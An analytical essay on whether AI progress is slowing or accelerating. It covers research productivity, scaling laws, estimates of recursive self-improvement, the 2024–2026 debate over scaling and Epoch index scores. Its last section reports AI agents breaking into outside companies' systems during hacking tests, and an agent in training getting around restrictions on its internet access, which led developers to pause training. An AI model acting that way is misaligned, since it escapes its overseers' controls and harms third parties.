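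### Ideas that become harder to find

In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published the standard way of testing whether ideas are getting harder to find. They write growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

They measure effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by effort.

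Computer chips are the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as at the start, so research productivity had fallen 18-fold, halving about every ten years. For the American economy as a whole, the paper found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold, leaving growth at a little over half its earlier rate.

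The national figures imply that research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort must double every 13 years, or rise by about 5.5% a year, to keep growth steady. If an industry does this for 39 years while growing at 2% a year, it ends with eight times as many researchers, each contributing an eighth as much to growth. The growth rate alone would not show this change. If the industry then stops hiring, growth falls to 1% by year 52, even though it keeps all its researchers and they work as hard as before. The hiring freeze triggers the slowdown, but steady growth had come to depend on constant hiring because productivity was falling. An observer would probably blame the freeze.

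Other fields show the same pattern. According to Thorstad, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991 while growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so research productivity fell by nearly half.

By this measure, AI is an extreme case. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, collects estimates that the efficiency of training methods has roughly tripled every year. Over the same period, the number of staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew more than threefold a year. If research effort also tripled each year while efficiency grew at a steady rate, research productivity halved in less than eight months.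 AI research could still have looked healthy throughout, because the growth in effort offset the fall in productivity.

Economists offer two main reasons for such declines. One is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, leaving the harder ones. The other is that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute anything new, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the "burden of knowledge". In American patent records, he found that inventors were getting older at their first invention, more specialised, and more reliant on teams. Thorstad concedes that AI systems could carry this burden much more easily than people. But he argues that they would still be left with the harder discoveries, because the difficulty of the remaining problems doesn't depend on who works on them.

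The size of the decline depends heavily on how output is defined. Under the formula, every doubling is the same amount of output, whatever the starting level. But a doubling of transistors in 2014 added about three million times as many as one in 1971, so measuring output by the number of transistors added, instead of by percentage growth, would show that productivity had risen more than 100,000-fold. Both measures are valid, but percentage growth is the natural one for asking whether an exponential trend can continue, which is usually what forecasters of AI want to know.

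A second objection is that researchers may be spread across more products. If twice as many researchers work on twice as many products, each product may improve as fast as before even though national research productivity has halved. Bloom and his co-authors studied individual products such as chips, crops and drugs to rule this out. Official growth figures may also miss improvements in quality, and many people companies count as researchers may be doing other work.

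Haste also lowers research productivity, probably more in AI than in other fields. A thousand people who start on a problem in the same year will duplicate one another's work, so they achieve less than a thousand times as much as one person. AI companies multiplied their staff and computers because investors gave them the money and rivals were close behind. Part of the apparent fall in productivity may therefore come from hurrying, and that part would disappear if the companies grew more slowly.

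### What ten times the computation buys

Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computation used to train it:

*E* = *k* × *C*^(−0.05)

Here *C* is the computation, *k* is a constant, and *E* is the reducible error, the part that a better model could remove. Some error always remains because no model can predict every next word. Using ten times the computation multiplies *E* by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Halving *E* takes 2^20, or about a million, times the computation.

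The exponent depends on how much of the error is irreducible. OpenAI treated all of it as reducible in its fit. DeepMind's Chinchilla study estimated the irreducible part and subtracted it. Its results imply an exponent of about 0.15, which means that ten times the computation removes about 30% of the remaining reducible error. Returns diminish in both cases, because each further cut of the same proportion requires multiplying an already larger amount of computation by the same factor.

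A small fall in average error can hide a large gain in ability. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on arithmetic, and the model's average error is 2 units per token. If the model learns arithmetic and its error on those tokens drops from 3 units to 0.5, its average error falls by only 0.025 units, or just over 1%.

Small errors add up over long tasks, which is often given as a different explanation but is only a partial one. A model that makes a mistake at 1% of steps will complete a hundred-step task without error 37% of the time, and one that makes a mistake at 0.5% of steps will do so 61% of the time. But if ten times the computation made mistakes only 11% rarer, the length of task that the model could finish half the time would rise by about 12%. For that length to rise much more, the improvement has to be concentrated in the skills that the tasks need.

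The measured gains are indeed much larger. Cunningham and colleagues report that ten times the computation goes with a rise of about 15 points on the Epoch index, or roughly a year's progress at the recent rate. Naam cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that METR's time horizon doubles with every five points. Together these figures suggest that a tenfold increase in computation, which cuts the error by 11% to 30%, lets models complete tasks about eight times as long. The true effect is probably smaller, because the models trained with more computation also tended to be newer and to use better methods.

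On the index, each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points, so progress can look steady while the price of a point rises exponentially. Noahpinion describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that finds the same pattern in spending, with AI progress speeding up but each unit of it costing more than the last. Progress from scaling would then slow as soon as budgets stopped growing exponentially, even if the scaling law still held.

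### The slowdown hypothesis

Some theorists expect AI progress to speed up. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Many writers call the resulting break in history the singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion from the history of technology. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) explains his view that each technology levels off in an S-curve but its successor rises more steeply, which keeps overall growth exponential.

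Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti replied in 2012 with what they called the slowdown hypothesis. They found none of the philosophical arguments against human-like machines compelling, but they doubted that surpassing human intelligence would be easy once machines had reached it, because the recent history of neuroscience and AI seemed to suggest it would be hard. AlexNet appeared the same year, so the history they relied on ended just before the field's fastest period of progress.

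Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, answered them in a comment printed with their chapter. He argued that evolution took far longer to get from the first brains to *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, than from *Australopithecus* to modern people. If each gain in intelligence were harder than the last, the later stage should have taken longer. He saw a similar pattern in the history of technology, with roughly constant inputs producing increasing outputs.

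Yudkowsky also argued that even modest returns would be enough for an intelligence explosion once machines improved themselves. For comparison, if each neutron in a nuclear reactor releases 1.0006 new ones on average, the number of neutrons grows about 400-fold in 10,000 generations, while at 0.9994 it shrinks 400-fold. He wrote that to avoid an explosion, returns would have to fall sharply just as AI passed the human level, and that nobody had proposed a realistic model in which they did.

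His evidence is weaker than his logic. Evolution was not directed at intelligence during the hundreds of millions of years before *Australopithecus*, so the later speed-up may reflect stronger selection for intelligence rather than easier steps. On technology, Bloom and his co-authors' figures directly contradict him, since research inputs rose enormously and growth did not. But the reactor comparison does expose a gap in Plebe and Perconti's position, because a forecast based on human researchers alone leaves out the effect of machines joining the research. One can try to measure whether that effect is above or below the reactor's threshold.

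A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy shows how much the growth of machine intelligence depends on the assumed returns. If a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its current level, growth is exponential. If the rate is proportional only to the *logarithm* of that level, intelligence after time *T* grows like *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than linear growth. According to the post, designing machines plausibly has diminishing returns of the kind seen in chess, though nobody can be sure.

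Thorstad makes the most careful version of the sceptical case, which concentrates on how long fast growth would have to last. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model in which world population would become infinite by 2026. Population had been growing that way for decades, but the pattern did not last. Rapid growth in AI would have to continue despite increasingly hard problems, physical limits such as energy, and bottlenecks. As an example of a bottleneck, if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous but the rest can't be sped up, the whole process runs only ten times as fast.

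He adds that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains in performance, and challenges believers to name a measure on which performance rises exponentially. This is his weakest argument. Every 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in rating mean exponential gains in those odds. A year later, METR also published a measure that grows exponentially. However, neither measure is intelligence in the sense Good had in mind.

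Thorstad acknowledges that falling research productivity may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His conclusion is therefore compatible with years of rapid progress, and it does not support the claim that progress will slow in the near future.

### Whether AI can offset the rising difficulty

In September 2026, Naam estimated from the best current data that the self-improvement loop, in which AI helps advance AI research, would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to do research autonomously at some point, but thinks it will still face diminishing returns unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough. He cites an Anthropic chart in which AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely alone.

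Cunningham and colleagues published a more explicit calculation in the same month. They ask when progress would accelerate with no further growth in human staff or computing power. The loop has three links, and it sustains itself if their product exceeds 1:

- *Return to research.* This is the percentage by which training efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. They set it at 1, because efficiency and effort both seem to have tripled each year.
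- *Efficiency to capability.* A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index, if it has the same effect as a doubling of computation.
- *Capability to research effort.* This is how much each extra point on the index adds to effective research effort.

With the first two values, the loop is strong enough if 4.5 extra points double research effort, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The older model scored 16 points lower and had no clear benefit for engineers when it appeared in early 2025. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, about 60% of what is needed.

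A loop of that strength dies out if left alone, but it still amplifies improvements that come from outside it. A 1% outside improvement leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. AI could therefore more than double the long-run effect of every new researcher or idea without causing an explosion.

The 9% is probably too high. The fourfold gain is a self-report that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely exaggerated, and it applies only to people, while research also needs computing power for experiments. In one formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45, so making staff four times as productive raises progress only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per index point. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those apply over the same 16 points, the gain is 2% to 4% per point and the loop would have to be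 about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two estimates may therefore depend on how far one trusts the gains reported by Anthropic's engineers.

The return to research matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues base it on a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, well below Ho's best guess of tenfold. The table varies that gain and keeps their other assumptions.

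| Efficiency gain per year | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 4% |

At tenfold a year, 9% per point would already be enough, but 5% would not. The calculation shows what needs measuring, but it can't yet rule out a self-sustaining acceleration.

Two further assumptions are doubtful. One is that better methods and more computation are interchangeable. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important methods help mainly at large scale. If so, efficiency would improve more slowly once computation stopped growing, and the loop would be weaker than it looks. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect the newest models to add more per point than older ones did, so the loop may be strengthening.

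Other writers expect feedback from automated research to outweigh diminishing returns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from earlier data that this could happen once AI carried out the research itself. Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, thinks AI research resembles the mathematics at which models suddenly became so good, because a computer can check the results. He estimates that an automated researcher, working ten times as fast as a person and around the clock, would do about 50 times as much work in a week. In the formula above, 50 times the labour with unchanged computing power gives only 8.6 times the progress, though that would still be a very large acceleration. Much depends on whether good results on quick, checkable experiments carry over to the largest training runs, which are too expensive to repeat thousands of times.

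The closest to direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found the company's models improving about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.

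Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, which is different from the training computation that METR ruled out. Counting the experimental computing separately brings AI's share below half. That choice is debatable, since on his account AI had made computing power more useful, which was part of the company's reason for buying more. Cunningham and colleagues include such purchases in a wider economic loop, in which better models earn money that pays for more computing. That loop can continue only while customers or investors provide the money.

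AI self-improvement can double the speed of progress while still being too weak to sustain itself, so even a confirmed doubling would not show that it is self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and can also become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. Several companies that share their improvements may together pass the threshold for self-amplification even if none of them does so alone. The process can later fall back below that threshold as the remaining problems get harder.

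Cunningham and colleagues think such temporary spurts are likely, because AI will be better at some parts of the work than at others. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the computation. If AI eliminates almost all the computation one process needs but cannot improve the other, total efficiency nearly doubles and then stops rising. Some components also have a natural limit. A program that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient, no matter how capable the AI that rewrites it. Outside observers would see progress speed up and then slow down, and might well conclude that the researchers had run out of ideas.

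## The dispute of 2024 to 2026 over language models

In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, an unreleased OpenAI model, had fallen short of expectations in internal tests. Within days Reuters and Bloomberg reported diminishing returns at other leading companies, as Time recounts. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI who had been a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. At the NeurIPS conference that December he said that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end", because computers keep improving but there is only one internet to train on. A year later, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he dated the age of scaling to 2020–2025 and said the field was returning to an age of research, now with big computers.

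The people quoted in November 2024 had at least three different limits in mind:

- *The scaling laws had failed.* Marcus told Time that companies had made predictions from supposed mathematical laws and "the systems are not meeting them". A spokesperson for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said it had seen no deviation from them.
- *Further gains were no longer worth much.* The founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz complained that more computing power no longer brought the same "intelligence improvements". That can be true even if the scaling laws hold, since they predict how well a model guesses the next token and say nothing about what the improvement is worth.
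- *The data were running out.* Marcus thought this might be the cause. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said good text was especially scarce in mathematics and reasoning, but expected companies to find new methods at each larger scale, with no overall slowdown.

Almost everyone involved had a stake in the answer. Time points out that Sutskever's new company had less computing power than its rivals and would benefit if scaling stopped working. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if his company could not produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company".

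The disappointing models were also a weaker test of scaling than the headlines suggested. Sevilla estimated that another step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would mean a model a hundred times the scale of GPT-4, which might need a million graphics processors, while the largest known cluster had 100,000. He also found that people at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected their next models to be able to write a doctoral thesis, so part of the disappointment may have come from expectations that were too high.

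### The headlines and the index

Epoch AI's index did not exist in 2024, but its scores for older models show what was happening then. The table's scores up to June 2026 come from one edition of Epoch AI's data. The September score comes from Epoch AI's later page on GPT-6 Astra, and the November score comes from Globaia, a website that charts the index.

| Date | Best model | Score | Points per year since the row above |
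|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | – |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 11 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 29 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 23 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 11 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 15 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 19 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | – |

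For almost a year after GPT-4, no model scored noticeably higher. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a record run at the top of the index. Growth picked up in the spring of 2024, months before Reuters and Bloomberg published their reports. By then, o1-mini had been available for two months and scored more than six points higher than the best model of June.

The flat year looks like a lull after an unusually large step. Epoch AI puts growth before April 2024 at about 8 points a year. The best score in April 2024 was 127.6, so that rate implies about 119 for March 2023. GPT-4 scored seven points more, which put it nearly a year ahead of the trend, and its rivals spent that year catching up. Scores then rose above the old trend instead of just returning to it. Even starting from GPT-4's high score, growth of 8 points a year would have brought the index to about 140 by December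 2024, and o1 reached 142.7. Growth since April 2024 has been about 15 points a year, so progress sped up after the lull. The earlier rate is unreliable, however, because Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

GPT-4's score is uncertain too. Its 90% confidence interval runs from about 121 to 130, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 121.9. Globaia's chart puts GPT-4 at 122, perhaps because it uses the June version or because Epoch AI has since recalculated the scores. If GPT-4 started at 122, the rise to 130 by June 2024 was about 6 points a year, which is slower than before but not flat. The apparent pause after GPT-4 may therefore be partly an accident of how one model scored on a few early tests.

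The reports of November 2024 could still have been accurate about Orion. They described large pretraining runs that the public could not see, while the index covers released models and reflects everything their developers did to improve them. It was a mistake to treat disappointing pretraining results as a stall in the whole field, as Marcus did when he told Time, "Now it seems like we are stuck," weeks before OpenAI released the full version of o1.

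### How people received GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and called it its largest model so far. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described it as giant and expensive, and warned that it would not break benchmark records. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher with early access, said its pretraining used about ten times as much computation as GPT-4's. He found everything a little better, but in ways that were hard to point to. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o. In April, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its API.

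GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the index, 11 points above GPT-4 and almost 9 above the GPT-4o of summer 2024. A year earlier it would have led by a wide margin, but in February 2025 it was five points behind o1 and four behind o3-mini, a small and far cheaper reasoning model.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and many people took it as proof that progress had stalled. Altman had compared using it to talking to a doctoral-level expert. On the first day, the component that decides how much reasoning a question needs broke down, and users got worse answers than they should have. Many also protested because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, whose manner they preferred. Within a week The New Yorker published Cal Newport's essay *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*

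GPT-5 scored only 2.5 points above the previous best model, o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months before. This was on trend, since 14 points a year is a little over two points in two months. The name GPT-5 suggested a step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and on the index it was. An older edition of Epoch AI's index gives 125.8 to GPT-4 and 104.6 to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 21 points, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 24, in slightly less time. GPT-4's improvement had seemed sudden, but users of GPT-5 had either seen most of the improvement already in o1 and o3, or had never tried the reasoning models and judged GPT-5 by its faster answers.

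One piece of evidence did support the sceptics of 2025, though they could not have known about it. Between o3 in April and GPT-5 Pro in October, the best score rose by only 3.2 points, about half the usual rate. Two months later it was almost five points higher. Ordinary variation would produce slow periods this long, and the confidence interval for o3 alone is three points wide, but a reader of the index in October 2025 would have had some reason for doubt.

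### A limit to pretraining or a better use for the money

Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Each earlier flagship model had used more than its predecessor. The drop is consistent with the claim that pretraining had hit a limit, but also with a simpler explanation, that OpenAI got more improvement from each extra dollar spent on reasoning training than on pretraining. Epoch AI favoured the second explanation and expected computation to rise again with GPT-6.

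To compare the two uses of money, one needs pairs of models that differ mainly in reasoning training. Epoch AI's scores contain a few:

| Without reasoning training | Score | With reasoning training | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129.1 | o1 | 142.7 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.8 | 5.7 |

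The evidence linking o1 to GPT-4o comes from outside reports, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has published how it built R1 on V3's pretrained network. It put the cost of the extra training at about $294,000, against some $5.6 million for V3, so about 5% more spending on training brought a gain of 6.6 points. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in computation goes with a gain of about 15 points. By that estimate, a larger training run would have needed nearly three times the computation to achieve the same gain as R1. The comparison somewhat favours reasoning training, because the costs leave out failed experiments and R1 uses far more computation per answer. But V3 had already learned from the output of an earlier reasoning model, so the measured gain is too small.

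With returns like that, a laboratory would have spent its next dollar on reasoning training even if pretraining was working exactly as the scaling laws predicted. Running costs also favored reasoning, because a larger model costs more every time someone uses it, while reasoning can be switched off for easy questions. Even before the November reports, Anthropic had updated its medium-sized model twice without updating its largest, and Google had done much the same.

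Pretraining also continued to produce gains. The best score by a model without reasoning training rose 11 points in a year, from 126.5 in February 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025. Epoch AI's average for such models is lower, at 6 points a year, because it includes the flat year before. In November 2025 Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, credited both pretraining and later training for Gemini 3 and wrote that there were "no walls in sight". He was promoting his own product, but Gemini 3 Pro scored seven points more than its June predecessor.

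The evidence for a limit on pretraining is therefore strongest for price and data. Companies could still improve models with more pretraining, and GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o, but each step cost much more than the last and good text was getting scarce. A cheaper method had also just become available. The best explanation is that pretraining ran into limits and laboratories also found a better return elsewhere, which probably mattered more in 2024 and 2025.

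However, reasoning training cannot explain the whole acceleration. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and says it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but OpenAI did not release the first reasoning model until September. The acceleration began with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were no larger than the best earlier models, as far as outsiders can tell. Better training data is a plausible cause, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published enough to confirm it.

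### Whether reasoning training was a breakthrough

Sevilla told Time that the improvement from letting a model think for longer was "something we already knew was possible", and pointed to an Epoch AI report of July 2023. DeepSeek-R1 appeared four months after o1-preview, and Google and Anthropic had reasoning models of their own by February 2025. Rivals could hardly have produced similar models so quickly if the method had depended on a secret new concept.

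DeepSeek's account of R1 explains how the method works and why it did not work earlier. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem with a known answer. A program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure then calculates an advantage for each attempt,

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

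where *r* is the attempt's reward. It makes the steps in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. In one experiment, DeepSeek started from the pretrained network with no worked examples at all, and the share of problems it solved at the first attempt on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

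If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but the chance is only 1.6% for a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs a pretrained model that already solves hard problems sometimes, and the models of 2020 rarely did. On this account, scaling up pretraining made reasoning training possible, which is one reason it succeeded only in 2024 even though its ingredients were old.

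Yue, Chen and colleagues examined this dependence further in a 2025 paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They tested models before and after reasoning training, giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the versions without reasoning training solved more problems with hundreds of attempts. The researchers concluded that the training had made existing abilities reliable without adding new ones. But a lucky guess can count as a solution in such a test, and the open models they used had received much less reasoning training than the leading commercial ones. Reliability is also very useful in itself, because a programmer cannot use a model that finds the right fix once in 200 attempts unless something else can identify it.

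Reasoning training was a breakthrough if the term includes the first working version of known ideas. It was also a change of direction, because companies moved computing power and staff to it from larger pretraining runs. The two descriptions conflict only if a breakthrough has to be a new concept. Someone who uses that standard can say that AI had its fastest measured improvement without a breakthrough, but can then no longer cite a lack of breakthroughs as a reason to expect a slowdown.

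### Whether the index favours reasoning models

The index could exaggerate the acceleration if its benchmarks contain mostly problems that reasoning training helps with. OpenAI's own results for GPT-4.5 suggest that this risk is real. The table shows two of them beside the index, one on AIME, the mathematics competition that DeepSeek used, and one on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
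|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SimpleQA | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Epoch index | about 129 | 137.6 | 141.5 |

A ranking by factual knowledge would have put GPT-4.5 first and o3-mini last. The index puts o3-mini first because so many hard benchmarks consist of mathematics, science and programming problems with checkable answers. Those are also the easiest problems to use in reinforcement learning. A different but equally reasonable set of tests would have shown a smaller jump in late 2024 and made GPT-4.5 look more successful.

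METR's time horizons only partly support the view that the acceleration is real. Epoch AI also found an acceleration in October 2024 on this measure, but of 40% instead of 90%. METR's tasks are longer and closer to real work, but computers score these tasks too. Models without reasoning training also improved faster in 2024 on the same benchmarks, which is better evidence that the acceleration is not purely an artefact.

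Results are less impressive on tests of other abilities. In July 2026 Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and found that they struggle to learn from experience. According to Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it*, Stanford's latest AI Index found that models with gold-medal results in mathematics could read an ordinary clock only about half the time. Robots succeeded at about 89% of tasks in simulation and 12% in real homes. These results show that the abilities are uneven, but measuring the rate of progress would require several years of scores on the same tests.

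### The sceptical case in late 2026

The most prominent recent statement about the limits of scaling comes from the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published on 10 November 2026. Stanford University runs the study, which asks a panel of experts the same questions every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the third panel, whose twelve members included Norvig. The panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021. It adds that scaling is running into limits of data and computation, which is moving the leading research towards reasoning and "inference-time compute", the computation a model uses while answering (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

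Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the study's panel now looks to better algorithms, more compact models and longer reasoning for further advances. The panel thinks the source of progress is changing but leaves open whether the pace will change, though her headline could easily be read as predicting a slowdown. It calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and says that if that pace continues, the next five should be just as surprising.

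Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), part of an annual series that began within AI100, sounds more optimistic than the AI100 report. According to Mint's summary, one of its findings is that AI "isn't plateauing" but accelerating. The two reports are compatible because the Index describes results, while the AI100 panel describes the inputs and methods behind them.

Two things weaken the AI100 panel's claim as a forecast. First, the shift to reasoning that the panel describes was already two years old. In IBM's *What’s next for AI?*, the business professor Seyed Emadi said of 2025, "we stopped making models bigger and started making them wiser". Second, the earlier AI100 panel had been too cautious. In a talk on the report, announced in Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), Wooldridge asked why the field's insiders had underestimated how far they could scale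 the Transformer.

The panel's economic warning is harder to dismiss. The panel finds that investment in data centres and chips has surpassed that of earlier booms, but that the benefits do not yet appear in economic statistics or company returns. If progress needs exponentially growing budgets, it could slow without any technical failure if investors lose confidence. Local opposition could also slow it. Constantin notes that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the week before the panel's report appeared.

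Bengio and colleagues consider three paths for AI progress plausible in the years to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for instance because data or energy became a bottleneck; it could continue at its present rate; or it could speed up if AI began to accelerate AI research. The possibility of a slowdown is a reason to plan for one, but it is not evidence that one has begun.

Josh You of Epoch AI made a more specific argument about reasoning training in *How far can reasoning models scale?*, published in May 2025. He pointed out that companies had been able to increase the computation used for it so quickly because they had started from so little. In DeepSeek's proportions, pretraining takes 100 units of computation and reasoning training takes 5. A tenfold increase in reasoning training raises the total by less than half, from 105 to 150. The next tenfold increase quadruples the total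 to 600, and the one after that multiplies it by 8.5. Josh You expected the rapid increases to end within about a year, after which reasoning training could grow only as fast as computing power in general.

His arithmetic is sound, and an early case seemed to confirm his concern. In July 2025 xAI said that it had used about as much computation for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining, yet Grok 4 scored no higher than OpenAI's o3 from April. But the best score on the index rose at 15 points a year in the first half of 2026 and faster after that, when progress should have slowed because further gains required much more computation. Companies may have found better training problems, returned to larger pretraining runs or gained from AI's help with the research. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed, and companies may not find another source of gains that needs little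 computation in time.

LeCun's objection to language models does not depend on how fast they improve. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what happens in the physical world. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals learn from seeing and acting. The results of robots in real homes support him. Advances in mathematics and programming neither confirm nor refute his view, since he never denied that language models would be useful there. But those advances have been large enough to make his 2023 description of language models as an off-ramp less apt.

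Marcus's record is mixed. He was right that pretraining alone would disappoint and that systems would need other components, such as code interpreters. His claim that the field was stuck proved wrong within weeks. He had warned of a wall since 2022 but, by his own account, did not know when it would come, which makes the warning very hard to refute. Since Sutskever announced the return to an age of research in November 2025, the best score has risen from 153 to 174, more than in any earlier twelve months in the table. Sutskever could reply that, in the same interview, he said models do much better on tests than in the economy.

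The last part of that rise was seven points in about two months, more than twice the usual pace, and Globaia asks whether it is a one-off. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift old scores by a few points. The scores of 167 and 174 come from different dates, so part of the jump may be due to recalculation.

### Slowing down by choice

In 2026 some companies paused training for reasons unrelated to a shortage of ideas or a change in research interests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had then imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until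 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI announced another pause in September after an agent in training got around the restrictions on its internet access. The pause covered all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. A few days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

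These pauses have had no visible effect on the index so far, and none should be expected. At 14 points a year, a two-week pause holds the index back by about half a point, while the confidence interval for a recent model such as Claude Fable 5 is more than six points wide. The best score also comes from whichever company is ahead, so it can rise while another holds back a model. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 in October, and Anthropic set a new record in November. A pause would have to last many months and include every leading company for an outsider to see it in the scores.

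The index covers only models that Epoch AI can test. If companies withhold their best systems, the public record will flatten even though research continues at full speed. If such a plateau appears in 2027, the first things to check would be whether companies have announced delays and whether their internal measures have also flattened.

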